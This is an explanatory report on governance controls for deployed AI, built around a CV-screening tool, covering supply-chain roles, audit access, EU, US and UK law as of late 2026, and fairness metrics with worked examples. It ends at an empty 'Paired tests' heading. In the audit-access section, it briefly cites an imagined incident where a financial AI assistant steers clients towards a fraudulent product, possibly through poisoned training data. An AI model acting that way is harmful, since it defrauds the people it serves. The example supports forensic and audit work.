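# Bias detection, transparency and human oversight as governance requirements for deployed AI systems

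## What are the three controls, and which firms are expected to apply them?

Bias detection, transparency and human oversight are three controls that lawmakers, standards bodies and public buyers expect around AI systems in use. Bias detection means looking for unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people. Transparency means telling people that a system is in use, what it does and where it fails. Human oversight means that a person understands the system's behavior well enough to question it, overrule it or stop it. All three controls apply to the deployed system, meaning the AI model in real use together with the software, settings and people around it, because a model that does well in laboratory tests can still be part of a hiring process that fails on all three.

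An employer might buy a CV-screening tool from a software firm that built it on a language model rented from another company and runs it on servers rented from a cloud company. The tool scores each application and passes the highest-scoring ones to a recruiter.

Suppose the score drops for anyone with a long gap in employment. The tool doesn't use sex, but it lowers the scores of more women than men, because more women leave work to care for children. This is disparate impact, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as a neutral-looking policy or practice that disproportionately harms a group with a protected trait. Bias detection has failed if nobody compares the results for women and men.

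Transparency fails if a rejected applicant never learns that software ranked the application, or if the employer never learns that the software firm tested the tool on CVs from a single industry. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes transparency, which concerns whether information about a system's design, data and use is available, from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. An employer can have extensive documentation for a tool and still be unable to explain an applicant's score.

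Human oversight can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a hiring tool may give the recruiter a button to restore a rejected candidate but show only the top thirty names, so the recruiter never sees the people it wrongly rejected.

### Where the trio came from

The three controls emerged as a set over several years. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles that the Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review* summarises as inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, robustness and accountability. Of the three controls, only transparency has its own heading there. The same year, an expert group of the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI that include all three controls, with oversight listed first.

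The version of the three controls closest to today's is in the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, whose five principles include protection from algorithmic discrimination, "notice and explanation", and access to human alternatives. It is now in the Biden White House archive, marked as historical material. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is still in use, though NIST is revising it. Its playbook advises organisations to monitor deployed systems for bias, document data and testing, and let people contest outcomes. The playbook describes "appeal and override", in which a human rules on the system's output, as common practice in information technology.

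These texts mostly cover products and the decisions made with them. More recently, companies that only host AI have faced similar expectations. According to Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the framework that the US Department of Homeland Security issued in November 2024 gave cloud and compute providers a role in AI safety alongside developers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) is far more detailed, with 243 control objectives and separate guidelines for five kinds of firm, including cloud companies. Its entries, as listed in Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, include "Bias and Fairness Assessment", "Explainability Requirement" and "Human supervision".

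It is not always obvious how these controls apply to a data centre. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) include an item on the physical location of data, under which auditors should verify that the host's risk management includes measures to "mitigate bias and ensure transparency in AI system storage and processing". It is hard to see how a disk could be biased, and the item offers no test for this. The same guidelines leave ultimate responsibility for compliance with the customer.

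### Who is in the chain, and what each party sees

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers, searched public documents and found links among about 9,700 organisations. They prefer the term "network" because firms hold several roles at once. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) divides the roles more finely, with separate roles for data providers and intermediaries. For a single product like the CV tool, a chain of five parties is accurate enough.

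| Party | In the CV example | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure provider | The cloud company | Machines, access records, resource use, encrypted customer data | CVs, scores, hiring decisions |
| Model provider | The company that trained the language model | Weights and training data; prompts at most from the tool's daily use | Who got an interview or a job |
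| Application provider | The software firm that sells the tool | Its own instructions, ranking code and scores | The inside of the rented model; often, applicants' demographics and final hires |
| Deployer | The employer | Applications, interviews, hires, perhaps demographic data | The inside of the model and the vendor's ranking method |
| Affected person | The applicant | The application and the result | The criteria, other people's results, sometimes the tool's existence |

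Encryption is much of the reason the cloud company cannot see its customers' data. The Cloud Security Alliance expects hosts to encrypt that data in storage and in transit, and to keep each customer's data separate. But a processor normally has to work on decrypted data, unless special hardware protects the data in memory as well. So "cannot see" sometimes means only that the host has promised not to look and has made looking difficult. The host can readily hand over metadata, such as who accessed a system and how much processing took place, but this would not reveal that women's CVs were scoring lower.

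Prompts, the text that goes into a language model, are a more awkward case because they include standing instructions that the software firm writes and the employer may never read. The firm could have told the model to favour graduates of certain universities, and the employer would have no way of reading that instruction. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of such instructions, describes each organisation in the chain as able to see only the prompts it added itself. This fits the employer well, but a model provider that runs the model on its own machines receives the full text. If the software firm runs its own copy of the model elsewhere, the model provider may see none of it.

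The employer knows who was hired but may not know applicants' race or disability unless they choose to disclose it. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviewed research and regulation on AI in hiring and found that both vendors and employers can lack the data they need. Vendors may not have reliable demographic data or the legal right to use applicants' data to develop a model. Platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed control applicant data that an employer may need for an audit, but have no obligation to share it.

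Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that if each firm tests only its own component, the tests miss bias that appears only when the components work together. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the component that extracts text from CVs processes every application from group A but loses 12% of those from group B because it has trouble with foreign qualifications. The ranking component then advances 50% of the remaining applications from group A and 44% of those from group B. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80% of the most selected group's rate is a sign of adverse impact. Each component passes with a ratio of 0.88, so neither supplier would find a problem. Together they advance 50% of group A and 38.7% of group B, a ratio of 0.77, so the tool as a whole fails.

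A software firm that cannot probe the model it rents also has to base its explanation of a decision on whatever explanation the model provider supplies. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) shows that explanations built this way can become increasingly unreliable.

This makes it hard to settle who should answer for the result, which is a separate question from what the law assigns to each party. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines place final responsibility on the customer, which suits hosts. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues instead that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have less power and are poorly placed to spot risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also casts doubt on whether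 the user at the end of the chain can carry responsibility alone, because suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality, and sometimes do not know that they have created a risk. The committee's view seems to fit the CV tool better, although no single firm in the worked example was best placed to prevent the harm.

### Why the inside of a model stays closed

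Model internals are a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the intermediate values it computes, and its training data and code. Firms keep them closed for several reasons, some of which are good.

Firms have commercial reasons to limit outside access to their models. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the product, and vendors of hiring tools protect their ranking logic as a trade secret. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also names lower security risk as a main benefit of giving outsiders no access before release. Training data and logs may contain personal information, and old CVs do. A cloud company that opened a customer's model to an inspector could breach its contract with that customer, and a software firm cannot grant access to a model that it only rents.

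Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, accept that leaks are a real risk but argue that inspection is still possible. An auditor could run tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room under legal restrictions. They also note that Google, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, a claim they call unsubstantiated.

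Auditors use "box" terms to describe how much access they had to a system. Black-box access means they could only send inputs and read outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit. White-box access means they could inspect the model's weights and intermediate values. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data, code and the developer's own test results.

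Grey-box access lies between black and white, but sources define it differently. For Casper and colleagues, it means a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it for access to everything around the model (logs, prompts, retrieved documents and configuration) but not its weights. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) equates it with "outcome access", and puts an audit of candidate-screening software from the firm pymetrics in that category. The label on an audit therefore means little unless the auditors list what they had access to.

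Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the differences with an imagined incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare logs with prompts and replay the parts it controls. The model provider can check whether someone poisoned the training data. A regulator who sees only the outputs has to experiment on a stand-in model, and reaches a much less certain conclusion. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the financial firm's position the most common in practice. An employer that buys a CV tool may be worse off, because the logs and prompts can belong to the software vendor. The employer then has only black-box access and its own hiring records.

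### Having a control, operating it and proving it

Documenting a control, operating it and being able to prove that it operates are three different things. NIST combines them when it asks for policies that are "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively". The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines separate them. The auditor first checks that a documented, approved process exists (a "policy examination"), and then looks for signs that people follow it (an "implementation validation"). For secure software development, the second check means interviewing staff and inspecting work tickets, code samples and scan reports.

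The recruiter's override button exists as a control once the employer has installed it and has a rule that recruiters may use it. The control operates if recruiters open rejected applications and sometimes change the result. Proving that it operates requires records made at the time. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend logging the system version used for each decision, the settings and thresholds in force, the timing of vendor updates, and any manual override. These records belong in an evidence file, which an organisation keeps to show that a control exists and works. Verma and colleagues use the word auditability for the wider property that outsiders can assess the system systematically, whether or not it is easy to explain.

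If an employer rents a model, some of the evidence in that file will come from the vendor. The Future of Privacy Forum compares AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, with NIST's framework. AI Verify's checklist advises users of third-party black-box models to assess the vendor's accuracy claim and the model's limits for their own use. This is sensible, because an employer that files the vendor's brochure without testing the model has evidence only of what the vendor claims.

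Records can also mislead about work done in-house. A recruiter who rereads fifty rejected CVs every Friday but writes nothing down is applying a control that no auditor can confirm. Another employer may keep a complete log, but if it shows one person approving 400 rejections in ten minutes, it is evidence that the rejections were barely reviewed.

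## What does the law require at the end of 2026?

The EU's AI Act contains rules on all three controls, but in December 2026 most of those rules do not yet apply to tools like the CV screener. Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Until then, employers that use AI to rank applicants are subject mainly to older laws on discrimination and data protection.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

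The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. Most of these duties fall on the "provider", the firm that puts the finished system on the market. For the CV tool, the provider is the software firm, the deployer is the employer, and the company that trained the language model counts only as the software firm's supplier.

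The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording of Article 10, which deals with bias. The software firm must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them. This duty applies to data sets, and Article 10 has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Article 9 also requires the firm to test the system against metrics and thresholds that the firm itself chose in advance.

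Article 10 is hard to apply to a rented model because the software firm cannot examine the text that the language model was trained on. A lighter version, covering only test data, exists for systems that involve no model training, but the CV tool uses a trained model. The firm's best hope is Article 25, which requires a written agreement with suppliers, including suppliers of AI models, on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply.

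Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically, in enough detail for the software firm and the employer to monitor it. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified a match. So a CV tool might well comply even if its logs don't show who overrode a score.

Article 13 requires the software firm to give the employer instructions that describe the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable risks, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to read the logs. The instructions must include the tool's performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". Employers would probably want that figure most, but the qualifier gives the firm some room to leave it out.

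Human oversight is split between the two firms. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the software firm must enable the overseer to do:

- understand the system's limits and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse it
- stop the system safely

These are design duties. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch a mistake.

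Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must supply overseers who have competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the tool, and must suspend it and alert the authorities if it appears to present a risk. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, though a vendor that hosts the tool may hold all of them. Before using the tool at work, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Applicants also have a right to know that the tool is helping to decide about them.

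Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. The deployer describes who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong, and then notifies the authority of the results. This duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. An ordinary private employer does not have to carry out this assessment for its CV tool.

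### What the EU changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of these duties were due to start. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The delay covers Articles 10, 12, 13, 14, 26 and 27 of the AI Act.

The delay could last much longer for some products. If a system is already on the market when the Act's high-risk duties start to apply to systems of its kind, the duties cover it only after a significant change in its design. According to the regulation's recitals, this depends on when the first unit went on the market, and a firm may keep selling units of the same type and model. A vendor that launches a CV tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it to new customers for years without meeting these duties,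 as long as the design stays the same. Software rarely stays the same, but the regulation leaves open whether a new version of the rented language model would count as a change to the tool's design. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

The Omnibus also changed who may use sensitive personal data to test for bias. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, health and religion. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. A new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. An employer can now rely on it to check whether its CV tool disadvantages applicants from ethnic minorities or disabled applicants. It would not need Article 4a to compare women with men, because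 sex is not a special category.

The employer may process sensitive data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, and it may not let other parties access the data. The ban on access could hinder outside audits, since an auditor would normally need those records to recalculate selection rates by ethnicity.

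Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to detect and correct bias once it applies. For deployers and for providers of other systems, the European Union states that the new permission "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". For now, EU law makes it easier to look for bias in the CV tool, but the AI Act does not require anyone to do so.

Some changes give the software firm more help from its suppliers. Breaches of the written-agreement rule in Article 25 can now lead to fines. The amended article also covers cases where somebody turns a general system into a high-risk one, as an employer might by using an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs. The employer then becomes the provider, and the chatbot's maker must hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow targeted testing. These duties don't apply if the maker has clearly specified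 that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to do that.

Other changes loosened the Act. Firms once had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support its development, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This duty already applies, and it is the closest thing in the Act to a current training requirement for the recruiter who oversees the CV tool. An equality body that wants a vendor's documents under the Act must now ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, to obtain them. The equality body keeps any powers it has under other laws.

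### What already binds an employer in the EU

Article 50, on notices and labels, has applied since 2 August 2026, regardless of a system's risk class. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that providers of systems that interact directly with people must make clear to those people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The article also covers synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and deepfakes or text on matters of public interest, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Providers must mark synthetic content in a form that machines can detect, and those whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December to comply. Deployers must give the notices about emotion recognition and deepfakes.

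Almost none of this helps a rejected applicant. If a chatbot interviews her, Article 50 requires its provider to make sure she knows that it is a chatbot, but the article does not apply to a CV tool that ranks her application without interacting with her.

Her right to an explanation is less certain. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of an Annex III system and significantly affect the person. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, and the Omnibus did not change it. However, the article covers only "high-risk" systems, and the provision that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the delayed part of the Act. An employer could therefore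 argue that no CV tool is legally high-risk before December 2027. It could also cite the exemption for systems already on the market. The right may exist today, but an applicant who relied on it would probably have to argue that it does first.

Older law is a safer basis for a complaint. EU equality directives ban indirect discrimination in employment, which is close to disparate impact in American law. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a CV score that recruiters nearly always follow could count as an automated decision, even though a person formally makes the final choice.

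### Colorado's repeal

In 2024 Colorado passed what the law blog Byte Back (2026) calls the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments. Businesses criticised both requirements as too broad, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that lawmakers had been trying to revise the law since the governor signed it.

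No employer ever had to comply with Colorado's original AI law, which was due to start on 30 June 2026 after an earlier postponement. According to Lowenstein Sandler, x.AI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, challenged the law in federal court, and the attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

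The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, including by ranking or scoring, so it applies to the CV tool even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The law exempts web hosting and data storage, which should exclude the cloud company. The company that trained the language model counts as a developer only if it intends or markets its model for such decisions.

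The new law drops the 2024 law's reasonable-care duty, risk-management programme and impact assessments. The remaining requirements mostly concern the individual applicant. The employer must give notice before it uses the tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. If it rejects an applicant, it must send her a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it within thirty days. She can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The 2024 law would also have entitled her to the principal reasons for her rejection, but the new law does not, so she may never learn why the software ranked her application low.

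She can also correct factual errors in her data, but not the score, and she can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer needs training and the power to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and may not default to the tool's output. As written, this is more demanding than anything in the EU's Article 14, which governs what an overseer is able to do. But the employer owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that a large employer rejecting thousands of applicants a week will surely try to use.

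The software firm must give the employer a description of the tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Both firms must keep records for at least three years, compared with six months for logs under the EU Act.

Existing law still prohibits discrimination by software in Colorado, and complying with the state's new act is no defence. Courts must divide fault between vendor and employer according to each one's share in the violation. Contract terms that make either firm cover liability for the other's discriminatory conduct are now generally void, which addresses part of the problem that the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained of.

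Only the attorney general can enforce the notice, record and review duties. If a firm can fix a violation, it generally gets sixty days to do so. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for enforcement in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need 40% of one employee's time.

Much of the detail depends on the attorney general's rules, which the act requires by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed a draft on 11 August, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. The draft would define "materially influences" more precisely, set out what the disclosures must contain, explain what counts as meaningful review, and extend duties to firms in the middle of the supply chain. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026)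 warns employers that the rules would create more operational work than the statute suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that x.AI's lawsuit, still pending when Polis signed the bill, could delay the start date.

### California and the federal government

Two California agencies regulate these systems. The Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, issued regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025 and clarify that discrimination law covers automated hiring tools. Employers must keep the related records for four years. The regulations do not require bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested, how well, and how it responded to the results. An employer that has never tested for bias therefore has a weaker defence.

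The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations give people notice of automated decision-making, access to information about it and, in some cases, a right to opt out. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply with these requirements by 1 January 2027. The agency also requires risk assessments, which Colorado has just dropped. Its definition of automated decision-making technology is narrower than Colorado's because it covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A recruiter's review takes the CV tool outside these rules only if the recruiter understands the tool's output, weighs other information and has the authority to change the result.

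Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and it remains there. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles federal job discrimination complaints, then moved to close cases that rested on disparate impact alone. Applicants can still sue, but they have to find and pay for the statistics that a federal agency might once have gathered. In May 2025 a federal court in California let an age discrimination case against the software firm Workday proceed on behalf of a nationwide group of applicants.

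The administration also opposes state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and singled out Colorado's 2024 law for criticism. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can discourage other states from passing one, and Lowenstein Sandler describes this order as one of the things that complicated Colorado's position. Some cities have rules too, such as New York's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

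### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. An applicant there relies on the Equality Act 2010, which bans indirect discrimination, and on data protection law, which Parliament loosened in 2025 to allow more decisions without human involvement. In return, people subject to significant automated decisions must be given information about them and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Public bodies must also consider how their policies affect equality, which can require them to examine a tool before they use it.

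The Joint Committee on Human Rights published proposals on responsibility in September 2026, but these are recommendations and do not change anyone's duties. For now, the employer is the most obvious party for the applicant to bring a claim against under the Equality Act.

### Was it right to narrow these duties?

The European Union says it delayed because the technical standards meant to show firms how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. In its view, keeping the original date did not justify the extra costs. This is reasonable, since a small software firm that had to "mitigate" bias in August 2026, with no agreed method and nobody to ask, might have done no more than buy a template and fill it in.

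Supporters of Colorado's change can similarly argue that reasonable care is a vague standard, which makes it hard for a firm to know in advance whether it has done enough. Notices and records are easier to check. Discrimination remains unlawful, so the threat of a lawsuit still gives firms some reason to test their tools.

Individual rights are poorly suited to finding bias. Suppose the CV tool wrongly rejects 200 people because of career gaps, most of them women, and ten of the 200 ask for a review. Even if the reviewer restores all ten, the other 190 stay rejected and the scoring rule stays the same. No single applicant can see the pattern, because that requires comparing results across hundreds of people. The employer can make that comparison, but it may prefer not to create evidence that a claimant could use in court. A duty to test removes that choice, but Colorado dropped this duty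 before anyone could learn whether it worked.

The EU's delay is easier to defend, because the duty to look for bias remains in law and has a start date. The exemption for systems already on the market is much harder to justify. Vendors might need until December 2027 because standards are missing, but that is no reason to exempt a tool launched in November 2027 for as long as its design stays the same.

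| Jurisdiction | Bias detection | Transparency | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, December 2026 | Permission to use sensitive data; discrimination bans; no AI Act duty to test a CV tool | Article 50 notices and labels; right to explanation uncertain | Limits on solely automated decisions |
| EU, from 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses) | Provider examines data and mitigates bias | Instructions for the deployer; notice to workers and applicants | Provider designs for it; deployer assigns competent staff |
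| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | No duty to test; discrimination liability remains | Notice before use; disclosure within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Review on request, if commercially reasonable |
| California | Testing counts as evidence in discrimination cases; risk assessments | Notice and access by 1 January 2027 | Genuine human involvement takes a tool outside the privacy rules |
| US federal | Agencies give disparate impact low priority; private claims remain | No general AI duty | No general AI duty |
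| UK | Ban on indirect discrimination; equality duty for public bodies | Information about significant automated decisions | Right to human intervention in those decisions |

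## How is bias detected in a deployed model?

The EU's AI Act does not specify a measure of bias, so anyone testing for bias has to choose one, and the choice can determine whether a tool passes.

### The measures

The simplest measures compare how often each group gets the favourable outcome, which for the CV tool means that an application reaches the recruiter. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get this outcome. Its impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The demographic parity gap, also called the statistical parity gap, is the difference between two groups' selection rates. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) defines this gap as the difference in a model's average prediction between two groups, which is equivalent for a tool with a yes-or-no output.

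Other measures compare the tool's decisions with the truth, such as whether an applicant could do the job. Equal error rates means that the tool makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group. Equal opportunity is a looser standard that requires only that qualified people have the same chance of selection in every group. Calibration concerns the tool's scores. Among people who score 70, for example, the same share should be qualified in every group.

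| Measure | Formula | Needs to know who was qualified? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Group members selected ÷ group members who applied | No |
| Impact ratio | Group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | No |
| Demographic parity gap | Selection rate of group A − selection rate of group B | No |
| False positive rate | Unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people | Yes |
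| False negative rate | Qualified people rejected ÷ all qualified people | Yes |
| Calibration | Qualified people with a given score ÷ all people with that score, compared between groups | Yes |

Employers rarely have the outcome data needed to check a hiring tool's predictions. They never learn how the people they rejected would have performed, and managers' ratings of the people they hired may carry the bias that the auditor is looking for. Lenders have the same problem, since they can't learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid a loan. An auditor of a hiring tool therefore usually starts with selection rates.

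### How much data a verdict needs

Suppose 400 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the CV tool passes 200 of the men and 38 of the women to the recruiter. The selection rates are 50% and 38%, a gap of 12 points. The impact ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.80. If it had passed two more women, it would have met the rule.

A verdict that depends on two people needs an error margin. For a ratio, statisticians usually calculate the margin on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

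√[(1 − 0.38)/38 + (1 − 0.50)/200] ≈ 0.137

The 95% interval runs from 0.76 ÷ e^(1.96 × 0.137) to 0.76 × e^(1.96 × 0.137), or about 0.58 to 0.99. The employer has some evidence that the tool selects women less often than men, but can't tell whether the underlying ratio is above or below 0.8.

Larger samples narrow the interval, though slowly. With *n* people in each group and selection rates near one half, the 95% margin on the gap is 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*). To estimate the gap to within 0.02, an auditor needs

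*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 4,800 people per group

A margin of 0.05 would require about 770 applications per group. Few employers receive 4,800 applications from a small minority group in a year, so most will have to work with wide confidence intervals.

The four-fifths rule does not account for this uncertainty. It also uses only the ratio between selection rates, which can mislead when the rates are very low or very high. Selection rates of 2% and 1% fail the rule with a gap of one percentage point, while rates of 90% and 75% pass with a gap of 15 points.

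The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978, but its official standing is now weak. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of employment law. The department said they pressured employers into racial discrimination. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind their interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027. These actions do not change the statute, and experts quoted in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) warned employers against abandoning adverse-impact analysis.

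### Why the measures conflict

A tool often cannot satisfy all of these measures at once. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in 2017 with an identity that links the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR), the base rate *p* (the share of a group that is qualified) and the precision (the share of selected people who are qualified):

FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − FNR)

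The identity follows from counting. Among *N* people, the tool correctly selects *p* × (1 − FNR) × *N*. Multiplying that by (1 − precision) ÷ precision gives the number it selects wrongly, and dividing that number by the (1 − *p*) × *N* unqualified people gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never selects an unqualified person.

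In a hypothetical example, a tool screens two groups of 1,000 applicants each, with 500 qualified people in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups, it selects 80% of the qualified applicants, and 80% of the people it selects are qualified. It selects 400 qualified and 100 unqualified people from group A, so its false positive rate there is 100 ÷ 500, or 20%. From group B it selects 160 qualified and 40 unqualified people, for a rate of 40 ÷ 800, or 5%. An unqualified applicant from group A is therefore four times as likely to be selected as one from group B. The overall selection rates are 50% and 20%, a ratio of 0.40, so the tool also falls far short of the four-fifths rule.

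Suppose the vendor equalises the false positive rates at 20% and the model still finds 80% of the qualified people. The model then selects 160 qualified and 160 unqualified people from group B, so precision for that group drops to 50%. Recruiters would soon notice that half of the recommended candidates from group B were unsuitable, and might start to distrust all of them.

In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) trained models on a standard set of US census records to predict who earned over $50,000. In their ordinary model, the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions was 17 points overall and 7.5 points among people who actually earned that much. When they trained a version to equalise the overall rates, the overall gap fell to 0.4 points, but the gap among people who earned over $50,000 rose to 32. An auditor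 who checked only the overall rates would have concluded that the model had become fairer.

No formula can determine which measure should take priority. For the CV tool, the most serious mistake is probably rejecting someone who could do the job, so equal opportunity is the better measure when the employer has reliable information about who was qualified. Without that information, selection rates are the better starting point, and a large gap between groups is a reason to investigate further.

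### Analysing logged outcomes

An auditor who has only a tool's outputs can begin with its real decisions. For the CV tool, the work goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose the outcome and the stage. Reaching the recruiter's screen and getting an interview are different outcomes, and only the former isolates the software.
2. Count everyone who applied, including people whose CVs the software failed to read.
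3. Keep decisions from different versions, instructions and score thresholds apart.
4. Attach each applicant's group, from whatever source is available.
5. Calculate selection rates, impact ratios and intervals for each group, and for combinations such as Black women if the numbers allow.
6. Repeat the calculation for each type of job.

The last step can reverse the verdict. Suppose the 500 applicants in the earlier example had applied for two jobs:

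| Job | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Sales assistant | 180 of 300 (60%) | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| Data analyst | 20 of 100 (20%) | 11 of 55 (20%) |
| Both jobs | 200 of 400 (50%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

Within each job, the tool selects men and women at the same rate. The overall ratio is 0.76 only because more than half of the women applied for the job that was harder to get. The employer might still ask why its standard for analysts is so high, but this result gives it no reason to suspect the scoring of bias.

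Splitting the data can also hide bias. If the tool marks down career gaps, an auditor who compares only men and women with similar gaps may find no difference in their results and clear the tool, even though the penalty for gaps is the neutral-looking rule that causes the harm. Auditors should adjust for things the job clearly requires and be suspicious of adjusting for anything else the tool uses.

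Logged outcomes cover the real applicants and the whole system, which no artificial test can match. But it is hard to separate the tool's behavior from differences between the people who apply.

### Paired tests

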